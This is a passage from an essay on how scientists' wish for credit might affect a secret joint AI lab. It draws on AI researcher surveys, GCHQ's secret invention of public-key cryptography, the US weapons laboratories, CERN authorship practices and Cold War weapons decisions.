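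A scientist needs to publish the method and the result to claim a discovery. A competitor would need the code, data and trained model to use that discovery quickly. Respondents therefore insisted most on sharing the parts that earn credit. Zhang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and there are innocent explanations for the weaker support for sharing the rest, such as the cost of releasing a large model or the privacy of the people in the data. But a secret joint lab would withhold the parts that these researchers thought everyone should publish. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the views of academics and people in industry.

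Fifty-nine per cent of the same respondents agreed that institutions should review research that might do harm before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues defined such a review as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could end in a decision to leave something out. A scientist might welcome such a review and still object to a government official who could block the whole paper.

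### Who did not answer, and what people leave out

These surveys probably miss many of the most competitive people. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and analysed answers from about 4 per cent of them. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. The invitation list came from published papers, so it would have left out anyone whose employer kept their work secret.

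More successful researchers also seem less likely to reply. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had an average h-index of about 14, compared with about 20 in a random sample of people who had not responded. (An h-index of 14 means that 14 of a person's papers have at least 14 citations each.) The under-represented researchers may simply have been older and busier, but their attitude to being first matters most.

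No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked frontier-lab employees how much they care about recognition or publication, or whether they would join a government project. Surveying lab staff is possible, as *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) shows. This pilot study of working life in AI received answers from 67 people at Google DeepMind and 42 at Google. The closest recent work on whether lab employees would join a government project is Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profits. It examines where the United States could find AI experts in a national-security crisis and the trade-offs of drawing on each sector, but not how many lab employees would agree to come.

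Asking AI researchers what motivates them might not be enough to find out. Darwin was ashamed of caring about priority even in letters to a friend, and AI researchers have further reasons to keep quiet about it. Their employers say they are building AI to benefit humanity, so a researcher who admits to wanting glory may look disloyal or even dangerous. Many are also wary of speaking publicly. By 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had withheld their names, although the two companies that employed most of them supported the statement.

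An anonymous questionnaire would make researchers less afraid of their employer's reaction, but no less tempted to think well of themselves. Not everyone plays down their ambition, however. Sun told 80,000 Hours that some founders in Silicon Valley engage in "vice signaling", or showing off how little they worry about harm. One startup advertises that it will automate all human labour. In those circles "doomer", a word for someone who fears disaster from AI, is a serious insult, though less so inside the labs. A young researcher who wanted to impress people in those circles might claim to be more ruthless than they were.

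A better survey would ask about choices instead of feelings. It could offer lab researchers two imaginary jobs, one paying $1 million a year with their names on published papers and the other paying more but keeping all their work secret. If most would not take the secret job for less than $1.3 million, publication is worth about $300,000 a year to them. The survey could also tell a random half of them that another team was pursuing the same idea, and ask everyone how long they would test their idea before announcing it, much as Hill and Stein did with structural biologists.

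### What their choices reveal

Real choices are harder to misrepresent than stated values, and the two don't always match. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents what made a job attractive and what had decided where they went after their doctorates. Doing good for society mattered less in the actual decision than in the attractive job. Location ranked below the top four features of an attractive job, but it was among the main considerations for 63 per cent when they chose. These are still people's own accounts of decisions made up to several years earlier, and they may have made their reasons seem neater than they were.

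In 2026 a doctoral student at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and work at AI labs, and had even picked dissertation topics that would help them get hired. This is second-hand evidence about a single cohort. If it is accurate, those students gave up years of publishing freely under their own names to join companies that keep much of their research private. People who mainly wanted fame among university scientists probably wouldn't have done that.

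The choice is much less informative about other kinds of ambition. The labs pay far more than universities and have far more computing power, and anyone who hopes to be among the first to build artificial general intelligence has to work at one. Students driven only by money, only by curiosity or by a desperate wish to make history would all have left Berkeley for the same lab. Their choices would differ only if some lab offered one of these things without the others, as a joint lab with modest pay and strict secrecy roughly would.

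### Whether they would work for a joint lab

The best evidence of goodwill towards a joint lab is from 2019. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust different organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations chosen at random, so each average is based on 56 to 114 answers.

| Organisation | Average trust |
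|---|---|
| An intergovernmental AI research body similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| The US government | 0.94 |
| The US military (rated only by people doing research in the United States) | 0.73 |

An international laboratory would therefore have started with more trust than the companies it replaced, while one run by the American government would have started with less. Forethought's project would be international but led by the US, so it could start with either more trust than the companies or less.

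Researchers may trust an institution without wanting to work there. Only 31 per cent of Aiken and colleagues' respondents said they were likely to consider a government job, compared with 68 per cent for a large company and 75 per cent for a university. They rated typical government jobs lowest for growth, colleagues and the freedom to pursue research interests, which were three of the four things they wanted most. A joint lab could offer much better colleagues, because it would employ most of the best people in the field. It would find it harder to offer freedom, especially if it told researchers to wait. It might also be unable to hire some willing researchers, because 108 of the 254 respondents were not American citizens, which could be a serious obstacle if the lab required American security clearances.

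Researchers who joined a joint lab might object to some orders much more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets by themselves. Such a threat is easy to make in a hypothetical case, and most of these people had other jobs to go to. But if even some of them meant it, the lab might lose more staff by accepting a military contract than by delaying a model for safety.

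None of these surveys covered how people would work once they no longer had rivals. The trust figures suggest that many AI researchers might welcome a joint lab, and the publication figures suggest that they would dislike keeping its methods secret. Neither helps much to predict whether two ambitious teams in that lab would share a promising result or hide it from each other until one had finished. The figures also date from a time when few AI researchers were rich. Someone who now owns several million dollars' worth of OpenAI or Anthropic shares would want to know how a merger would affect those shares before deciding how much to trust it.

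## How secret programs give scientists credit

Researchers in a secret joint lab would still compete to be first if they were satisfied with credit from their colleagues and directors. Spy agencies and weapons laboratories have employed ambitious scientists on these terms since the 1940s. Researchers who weren't satisfied with that credit would have much less reason to hurry, and probably less reason to join.

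### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering all those keys was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Like everyone else, he assumed that the key had to be shared. Then he found a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line to drown out the speaker's voice, and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper could not subtract the noise, because only the recipient knew what it was. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalled wondering in bed one night whether written codes could work this way, and proving within minutes that in theory they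 could.

In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares public-key cryptography to handing out open padlocks and keeping the only key. Anyone can lock a message in a box, but only the person with the key can open it.

Ellis could not find the mathematics for such a padlock. Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old who had just given up a doctorate in number theory, heard about the problem from his mentor at GCHQ one afternoon in 1973 and solved it that evening. His padlock is the product of two large prime numbers, which is easy to calculate but very hard to split back into the primes. In a toy version, the recipient picks the primes 5 and 7 and announces their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate the exponent that reverses this, 11. Raising 18 to the 11th power and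 dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2. With primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper has no practical way to find that exponent.

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, described a different solution in January 1974. He later simplified it into a method in which two people each send the other one number, and both then work out the same secret key. GCHQ told its allies about these discoveries but did not use them, because they would have been slow and expensive to run on the computers of the time.

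Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in June 1976 and, a few months later, Williamson's simplified method. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. The two methods later secured much of the internet. GCHQ did not publicly disclose its own earlier work until December 1997.

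GCHQ's claim to priority rests on papers that it chose to release itself. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* counts six of them, written between 1970 and 1987. GCHQ announced the discovery twenty years late, which invites suspicion. But *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history from America's National Security Agency (NSA), describes an internal NSA memorandum of October 1976 that already mentions Williamson's top-secret paper of 1974. The memorandum's author was writing for colleagues, not the public. Diffie also accepted that GCHQ had made the same invention independently.

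### What the three men had instead of fame

Ellis and his colleagues kept many academic habits. Ellis wrote that he had "published" his proof in 1970, although only people with permission to see it could read it. Williamson's 1974 paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, ends with references to Ellis and Cocks, as an open paper would. Because Ellis had often described Williamson's simplified method to colleagues, some of them thought it was Ellis's own. In his 1987 account, he repeated that "the credit belongs to Malcolm Williamson". No outsider knew of the work then, but Ellis still cared enough about credit to correct the record for a few colleagues and perhaps for later historians.

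Secrecy may have made the three GCHQ cryptographers, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, less hurried. Williamson circulated his simplified key-exchange method in August 1976, long after he had thought of it, according to Ellis. A university scientist who waited that long would have lost priority to Diffie and Hellman, whose first paper had appeared two months earlier. But a single delay is weak evidence, since Williamson may have been busy or have doubted that the method was secure, and GCHQ had no plans to use it.

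Cocks remembers the agency as more collaborative than a university. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says that academics don't give seminars on ideas they can't make work, while people at GCHQ want solutions and "don't really care if they're yours, or a colleague's". Academics who joined had to learn to share unfinished work and to do without public recognition. His account supports the case for a joint lab, because it suggests that newcomers can pick up less competitive habits. But Cocks became the agency's chief mathematician, and someone who left in frustration might describe it differently.

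The men who found public-key cryptography in secret felt differently about waiting for credit. Cocks learned that outsiders had rediscovered his method when he read about it in *Scientific American*. He later told Chalkdust that there was "some reassurance about being in the shadows". Williamson told The New York Times in 1997 that he had felt bad when others found the solution, but had accepted secrecy as a condition of working for the government. In the same article, reprinted in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), Hellman sympathised but pointed out that the British had agreed to work in secret.

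Ellis's feelings are harder to make out. In 1982 Diffie, who had heard rumours, persuaded him to go to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent the idea. By Ellis's account, he replied that Diffie had invented it. When Diffie suggested that Ellis and Cocks must be annoyed to see others get the credit, Ellis said he could not discuss such matters. He then walked Diffie, who had drunk three pints of strong cider, around the town until he sobered up. Diffie recalled that within an hour of their meeting Ellis had told him, "You did much more with this than we did." Ellis's account was a report to his employers, who would not have been pleased to read that he had said this. If Diffie remembered correctly, Ellis, though discreet, wanted the one person who would fully understand his achievement to know about it.

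GCHQ was about to reveal the discovery in 1987, but according to Singh it backed out after a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. Ellis died on 25 November 1997, about a month before the announcement. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers honoured the three men in 2010, the Royal Society elected Cocks a fellow in 2015, and the NSA inducted all three into its Hall of Honor in 2021. Cocks said then that Ellis should get the main recognition.

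The outsiders did much better. All five eventually received the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. CIOL's *Secret coding inventors finally win recognition* notes that the company that sold the RSA method was bought for $2.1 billion in 2006. In *Dr Clifford Cocks CB*, an address given when Cocks received an honorary degree, Smart (2008) remarked that Cocks had no shares in any such company. Smart added that Cocks was beaten to publication a second time in 2000, when a Stanford team announced a way to do identity-based encryption, another long-sought goal that Cocks had reached a few years before.

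Late credit is also worth less to the person waiting for it. Someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would value recognition that comes in 24 years at about 30 per cent of what it would be worth today. At 10 per cent a year, it would be about 9 per cent.

The GCHQ case also shows that a small audience can misjudge the importance of a discovery. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier accepts that the agency found the mathematics first but says it never understood the significance. Cocks admits that he had no idea how important his evening's work would be. A secret joint lab that gave credit internally would depend on a few directors to recognise a good idea.

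### Status inside the weapons laboratories

American weapons laboratories had many more scientists to satisfy. In *Secret Science*, Westwick (2000) describes how they built a "classified community" with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. In his account, scientists accepted secrecy during the Cold War partly out of patriotism and partly because it was practical. This community let them exchange results and make a name for themselves. The NSA had a similar outlet, the *NSA Technical Journal*, in which an agency mathematician warned in 1979 that the spread of public-key cryptography would make eavesdropping harder.

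Some secret work was eventually released. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, explained the declassification system to physicists who had to "stand by helplessly" while officials considered their papers. Other scientists made many of the decisions about what to release. Researchers could therefore hope for ordinary credit later, but could not know when it would come or how much of their work officials would release.

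The small audience was bad for the work. *Working with Secrets*, a page from LASG, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, quotes interviews from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book *At the Heart of the Bomb*. A young designer at Los Alamos complained that nobody reviewed his group's work and that people could do it badly without anyone knowing. He was unhappy there and wanted to leave, so he may have exaggerated. Other scientists told Rosenthal that they could not list secret projects on a public résumé, and that the longer they stayed, the harder it became to find other work. Researchers whose reputation does not help them elsewhere depend heavily on their directors' opinion of them, so they may compete harder for the directors' attention than they would at a university.

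The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent two and a half years studying scientists at Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons design laboratory, for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He found that security checks reinforced the scientists' sense of belonging to an elite. They were proud of their skill, enjoyed the equipment and treated nuclear tests as rites of passage, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). A successful test partly served the purpose that publication serves for other scientists, because it proved to the people whose opinion mattered that a designer's calculations were right.

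This way of earning respect gave designers a stake in further tests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* observes that Livermore mainly produced tests, while other sites manufactured the weapons, so a test ban would have hurt it more than any other arms-control measure. In a joint AI lab, the closest equivalent to a nuclear test would be a very large training run. If researchers earned their standing by leading one, the most influential of them would also lose the most from a pause.

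After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, a secret decree made the project's leading scientists Heroes of Socialist Labour and gave them Stalin Prizes, cars and country houses. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), repeats a story, possibly a joke, that Lavrenty Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, based the awards on the punishments planned for failure. Those who would have been shot became Heroes, and those who would have received long prison terms got a lesser honour. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became a Hero three times while few people outside the programme knew why. A state can evidently give scientists rank and comfort without publicity, although these prizes were for bombs that worked.

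American officials have sometimes given a public prize for secret work. In 2003 Seymour Sack, a Livermore designer, received the Enrico Fermi Award alongside two scientists known for research on neutrinos from the sun. Their research was public, while most of Sack's designs remained classified. The government praised him partly for making weapons safer, with explosives that are hard to set off by accident and cores that resist fire. The award is a useful precedent for a joint lab that wants to honour safety work it cannot describe in full. However, Sack's improvements made weapons safer to keep, and there was no comparable prize for designers who advised against building a weapon at all.

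Military organisations often prefer to credit the group. Howes, comparing military customs with those of physicists, includes the rule that the commander takes the credit and the blame for everyone's work. The Royal Academy of Engineering also recognised a group when it gave a medal to the whole of HMGCC, a secret British engineering centre. According to the Academy's *Britain's secret tech centre wins special award*, the medal honours the centre's engineers "past, present and future". Engineers there can be proud of the medal, but it does not show who came up with a particular idea.

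### Who invented the hydrogen bomb

Scientists in secret programmes also argue about credit. In early 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, both at Los Alamos, found the design for a hydrogen bomb that Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet". Ulam suggested using the explosion of one atomic bomb to compress a second charge. Teller saw that radiation from the first explosion would do this better than the shock wave. They signed a joint classified report that March, but people were still arguing about how much each had contributed after both men had died.

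Teller, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb for years, credited Ulam with an imaginative suggestion in *The Work of Many People*, a 1955 article in *Science*. In 1999 he told *Scientific American* that he had contributed and Ulam had not. In his memoirs, published in 2001, he called the 1955 credit a white lie told to soothe hurt feelings. Hans Bethe, who knew both men and had read the secret papers, at first gave Teller most of the credit. He later joked that Ulam was the bomb's father and Teller its mother, because Teller had stayed with the child.

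Richard Garwin, a 23-year-old physicist spending the summer of 1951 at Los Alamos, turned their idea into a design for the first full test. The public knew Teller very well and Ulam less well, but few outsiders knew about Garwin's part until 2001, when The New York Times reported that Teller had credited him with the design in a statement recorded in 1979. Secrecy also made the quarrel harder to settle, because historians without a clearance could read only fragments of the reports.

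The bomb was famous, though, and newspapers were calling Teller its father within a few years. He and Ulam were arguing over public honour as well as their colleagues' opinion, so the case does not show how people behave when no fame is on offer. Scientists at a joint AI lab could become famous too. The lab could hide its methods, but the public would hear about a system that cured a disease or proved a famous theorem, and journalists would want to know who had built it. The quarrel is also evidence about how scientists remember a discovery rather than how fast they made it, and nothing suggests that Teller and Ulam were racing each other in 1951.

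### Papers with thousands of authors

An open joint lab could publish, as CERN does, and share the credit widely. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN, each list around 3,000 authors on a typical paper. In 2015 they published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle whose discovery they had announced three years earlier. The paper had 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages.

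ATLAS lists its authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell from the order who did what. A newcomer qualifies as an author in about a year, partly by doing technical work that the whole experiment needs, such as calibrating a detector. After that, the physicist's name goes on every paper, including those they didn't directly contribute to.

A university choosing between two of these physicists learns almost nothing from their publication lists, so it looks at who led an analysis group, who presented the experiment's results, and what senior colleagues say in letters of recommendation. Internal notes name the few people who carried out each analysis, and a doctoral thesis has a single author. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who studied CERN experiments for *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), also described frequent gossip about whose work others could rely on.

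Equal authorship therefore does not produce equal credit. In the simple race between four researchers, splitting the prize equally removed almost all the reason to hurry. But physicists who want one of the few permanent jobs are still competing for most of a prize, which senior colleagues divide in private. Someone designing a joint lab would need to consider how it promotes people, because listing everyone as an author might change very little.

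Prize committees have struggled with the same problem. The Nobel committee honours at most three people, and in 2013 it rewarded the Higgs discovery by choosing two of the theorists who had predicted the particle. A special $3 million prize in 2012 went to seven leaders of the experiments and of the accelerator. In 2025 the privately funded Breakthrough Prize instead named 13,508 researchers from four CERN experiments. The money supported doctoral students, since an equal split would have been about $220 each.

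CERN also kept two teams in competition without letting either scoop the other. ATLAS and CMS searched for the Higgs boson separately and kept their results from each other as far as they could, so that each would be an independent check on the other. They announced the discovery on the same day in July 2012. A joint lab could have its teams announce together in the same way. The teams would still compete for the better result, but neither could gain credit by finishing its checks a week early.

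Not everyone shows such restraint. In April 2011 somebody posted on a physics blog part of an internal ATLAS note that claimed signs of a Higgs boson. The collaboration had not yet reviewed the claim, and more data showed that it was wrong. Without the review, 3,000 people might have put their names to a false discovery. Nobody has established who leaked the note or why.

### Giving credit for restraint

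A secret joint lab could combine several of these methods. Its managers could start a classified journal for the whole staff, which would let researchers build reputations and expose bad work to criticism. Readers would credit whoever published first, so the journal would also keep the priority race going inside the lab. MAGIC's separate compartments would weaken that race by limiting the audience to a handful of colleagues. They would also hide mistakes, which matters more when the mistakes concern the safety of a powerful system.

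The lab could also keep a dated archive of its discoveries and promise to open it after a fixed time. Researchers told to wait would know they could still prove their priority if an outsider published first, as Cocks eventually could. They would lose less by waiting, but only if they believed the promise. GCHQ's experience with *Spycatcher* shows that an unrelated embarrassment can easily delay disclosure by ten years. An outside body could hold the archive and release the names and dates even if the methods stayed secret. Two teams in the lab might still race to deposit an entry first.

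Neither the journal nor the archive rewards anyone for holding back, though ATLAS's rule about technical work comes closer to doing so. A joint lab could require everyone to spend several months testing other teams' models before putting their name on any report, which would make testing a normal part of a successful career. People might rush through it as a chore, so the lab would need to give the best testers the same promotions and prizes as the people who built the models.

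Cancelling an experiment is harder to reward than testing a model because it leaves nothing to show. A director cannot easily tell whether a researcher stopped for a good reason or ran out of ideas, and this same difficulty led science to reward results instead of effort. The lab could more easily remove the penalty for stopping. When managers halted a project, they could record what the team had found, credit its members by name and count the work towards promotion as if they had finished it. The biologists Hill and Stein studied feared losing far more than they did, so the lab would have to give this credit visibly and often before anyone relied on it. It would also have to watch for researchers who started alarming projects hoping for credit when managers halted them.

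## When weapons scientists pressed for more powerful weapons

If a government closed every frontier AI lab but its own, it would depend on that lab's scientists to tell it when to slow down. The American, Soviet and Indian governments depended on their weapons scientists in much the same way. Some of those scientists urged restraint, but others campaigned for weapons nobody had asked them to build, and fear of an enemy was not always the reason.

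### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen so cheap that designers can make the weapon almost as powerful as they like. Edward Teller took up the idea in 1942 and spent most of the last year of the war on it, while his colleagues at Los Alamos worked on the atomic bomb. After the war, the idea got little attention. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949, including two months by Teller. On 23 August 1949, Teller put it last on a list of topics for a meeting about weapons.

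Six days later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez decided that America should respond with a hydrogen bomb. On 7 October they met Teller and others at Los Alamos, who thought the project had a good chance of success. Three days later they told Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, that the Soviet Union might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war. Teller wrote to colleagues that the situation would be "hopeless" if the Russians got the weapon first. By 17 October McMahon was making the same argument to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

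The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Most of its members had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947, and on 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". When eight of the nine members met a week later, Isidor Rabi at first favoured it and Enrico Fermi thought they had to explore it. James Conant, the president of Harvard, objected on moral grounds and persuaded the others. By 30 October nobody present would endorse an all-out effort.

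The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort to build a hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members wanted an unconditional promise never to build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that America could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. Fermi and Rabi would have made the promise depend on a Soviet promise, since they expected existing instruments to detect any test. The committee opposed only the hydrogen bomb, and in the same report it asked for more battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of new plants to make bomb material.

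Alvarez, who had not been invited, waited outside the building and had lunch with Oppenheimer on the Saturday. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) quotes Alvarez's testimony that Oppenheimer expected the Soviet Union to build a hydrogen bomb only if America did. He said he still could not understand this "odd point of view". Alvarez went home thinking the programme was dead.

The AEC's commissioners voted three to two against the bomb, but Lawrence, Teller, McMahon and a dissenting commissioner, Lewis Strauss, kept lobbying for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "intolerable" that the Soviet Union might have the weapon when America did not. A senator let the secret slip on television in November, and President Truman then barred the government's scientists from discussing it in public. He approved the project on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting.

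Members of the advisory committee blamed secrecy for their defeat, but an open debate might not have changed the decision. A poll around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour of developing the hydrogen bomb and 18 per cent against. Galison and Bernstein think Truman's decision was virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, opinion in Congress and the advice of his secretary of state, Dean Acheson. However, Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller had caused some of the alarm in Congress, and they probably influenced the timing of the decision more than its outcome.

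Truman could not make anyone work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe refused on moral grounds, and Los Alamos struggled to recruit other leading theorists. John Wheeler started a separate design group at Princeton because physicists would not come to Los Alamos. He tried to recruit Richard Feynman, telling him that he saw at least a 40 per cent chance of war within months, but Feynman declined. Physicists could refuse because universities had plenty of other work for them, whereas the staff of a joint AI lab would have nowhere else to do frontier research.

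The refusals weakened after the Korean War began in June 1950. Bethe agreed to consult, hoping to find that the bomb could not be built, and joined in earnest after the "technically sweet" design of 1951 ended that hope. According to Time, Teller told the 1954 hearing that moral support from people like Oppenheimer in 1945 would have produced the bomb about four years sooner. That is doubtful, because the design Teller was promoting in 1945 ran into severe technical problems and nobody had yet thought of the 1951 design.

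The objectors also lost their positions. In spring 1952 several chemists who had supported the hydrogen bomb urged Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the committee, and Oppenheimer, Conant and Lee DuBridge left that summer. Two years later the AEC took away Oppenheimer's clearance. Everyone who testified against him had favoured the bomb in 1949. Governments choose their own advisers, so after a few such disputes the scientists inside a state monopoly may mostly be people who agreed with the last decision.

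### What Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller wanted

Lawrence was probably frightened. He had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds in late 1945 and had paid it little attention since, but he changed his mind within weeks of the Soviet test. Alvarez testified that he had dreaded waking up to newspaper pictures of a hydrogen bomb exploding off the coast of Siberia. The record of their talk with McMahon shows that they expressed this fear in 1949, well before they had to justify themselves at a hearing.

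Lawrence also had a laboratory to support. It specialised in particle accelerators, and Hacker (1993) notes in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* that it had found almost no military use for them since the war. The hydrogen bomb seemed to need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made with neutrons. Lawrence and Alvarez first proposed building a reactor to make it, but the advisory committee suggested giving the design to Argonne, a laboratory near Chicago. In January 1950 Lawrence's laboratory proposed a giant accelerator instead, and the AEC approved a prototype little more than a week after Truman's announcement. Its vacuum chamber was sixty feet long and sixty feet across, and the machine never ran without trouble. The AEC ended the project in August 1952, after new uranium finds and cheaper reactors had removed the need for it.

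Money helps to explain why Lawrence's answer to a Soviet bomb included an accelerator, but not why he began to campaign in October 1949, since the laboratory had wanted military work for years.

Teller's motives are harder to separate. He was working on the hydrogen bomb in 1944, when America's enemy was Germany, so fear of the Soviet Union cannot be the whole explanation. That fear may have become a large part of his motivation by 1949, when a communist government ruled his native Hungary. But he also wanted recognition. At a conference in June 1951, where most of those present were ready to accept the new design, he was furious at being left off the list of speakers and insisted on presenting it. He then largely stayed away from Los Alamos, where the bomb was being built, spending two weeks there in the six months from mid-October. He thought the laboratory was slow and badly led. If he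 had cared only about having the bomb soon, he would probably have helped anyway.

Teller in turn suspected Oppenheimer of ambition. He told the FBI in 1952 that Oppenheimer had achieved greatness with the atomic bomb and might resent any attempt to improve on it. There is no good evidence that Teller was right, but ambition can lead scientists to resist more powerful technology. A scientist who is famous for today's best system could lose standing if someone builds a better one, and might see safety as a respectable reason to delay it.

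### How Teller got a second laboratory

Teller wanted a new laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The AEC was reluctant, so he looked for support elsewhere. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) says that the AEC's resistance began to weaken when the Air Force took his side in late 1951. Lawrence then offered a disused naval air station at Livermore, where his accelerator stood and young physicists from Berkeley had prepared instruments for a nuclear test. Oppenheimer and the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, had opposed a second laboratory, but they later testified that a ready site and an experienced team had changed their minds.

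Teller recalled that Lawrence encouraged him to argue for the laboratory and promised every support if the government agreed. In Teller's account, Lawrence did not say that he would argue for it himself.

Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a budget of $600,000. Los Alamos tested the first full hydrogen device about two months later, too soon for the new laboratory to have made much difference. Livermore's own first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, did so badly that onlookers called them fizzles, but by 1954 the laboratory had more than a thousand staff and $14 million a year. It kept growing even while a moratorium stopped it from testing weapons between 1958 and 1961. The two laboratories competed over warhead designs for decades, which is the subject of Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics*.

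A joint AI lab could end up with a competitor in the same way. A researcher who disliked the director's caution would need only one ministry or member state willing to pay for a second site. The new site's staff would have their own reasons to want larger projects, whatever the site was originally built for.

### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, scientists at Livermore were working on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. In theory, its X-rays could destroy missiles in flight just before the blast consumed the device. President Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in March 1983, and that December Teller wrote to the president's science adviser about the laser's progress. Roy Woodruff, who directed the research, thought this letter and later claims by Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were much too optimistic. Woodruff resigned as associate director in 1985. *Teller Gave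 Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports his charge that the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, knew the claims were wrong and would not let him send corrections.

*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), confirmed that Woodruff had written letters of clarification and withheld them at the director's request. It also found that Woodruff and other managers had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. The scientists the GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's claims about the laser, which never became a weapon, were accurate. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that a congressman called the investigation biased and asked the GAO to retract it, and that the agency refused.

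Teller had warned about Soviet weapons for decades, and probably did fear that the Soviet Union would build such a laser first. That fear would explain why he wanted the research, but it doesn't explain well why he would exaggerate the results, if he did, because a government that fears an enemy needs to know what its own weapons can do. Wanting money is a better explanation. So is the ordinary optimism of someone who has staked his reputation on an idea, in which case he may not have been dishonest.

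Woodruff wanted officials to hear an accurate account of the research and was not trying to stop it, but even that was difficult. In a 1988 letter to the Los Angeles Times, a group of Californian scientists said it had made material about the dispute public "over Woodruff's strenuous objections". The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports that the energy secretary, John Herrington, then went to Livermore and told weapons scientists not to air their disagreements in public. Under MAGIC's secrecy rules, outsiders might never have learned that the head of the research disagreed with its most famous advocate.

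### Soviet biological weapons

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences before he was forty. In the early 1970s he told military and political leaders that the Soviet Union had fallen behind in genetics and that genetic engineering could produce better biological weapons. Ken Alibek, who helped run the resulting programme and left for the United States in 1992, describes the campaign in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). Although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 that banned biological weapons, its leaders set up a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which hid weapons research behind civilian work. One aim was to make disease-causing bacteria resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues asked the world's biologists to put off similar experiments.

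Ovchinnikov may have been afraid of the United States. Many Soviet officials did not believe President Nixon's 1969 announcement that it was giving up biological weapons. But his field also needed money. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, had crippled Soviet biology for a generation, and the armed forces could pay for equipment that civilian scientists could not get. The research Ovchinnikov proposed to the generals was almost exactly what molecular biologists would have wanted to do anyway.

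On this evidence, Ovchinnikov's main motive was probably to win funds, mixed with ambition for himself and his field. This judgment is tentative because most of the records are closed, Ovchinnikov died in 1988 before outsiders knew much about the programme, and former participants have reason to blame a dead superior.

### India's 1974 test

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Within days Homi Bhabha, who had founded India's nuclear programme, said on the radio that atomic explosives were cheap. He died in 1966, and his successor, Vikram Sarabhai, was much less keen on them. After Sarabhai's death in 1971, two other scientists, Homi Sethna and Raja Ramanna, pressed for a test. George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) gives scientists a leading part in the decision to test and the armed forces almost none.

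Ramanna recalled in his memoirs that at one of the last meetings two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's closest advisers spoke against the test. He replied that the preparations were too far advanced to postpone it. Gandhi sided with him, and on 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device.

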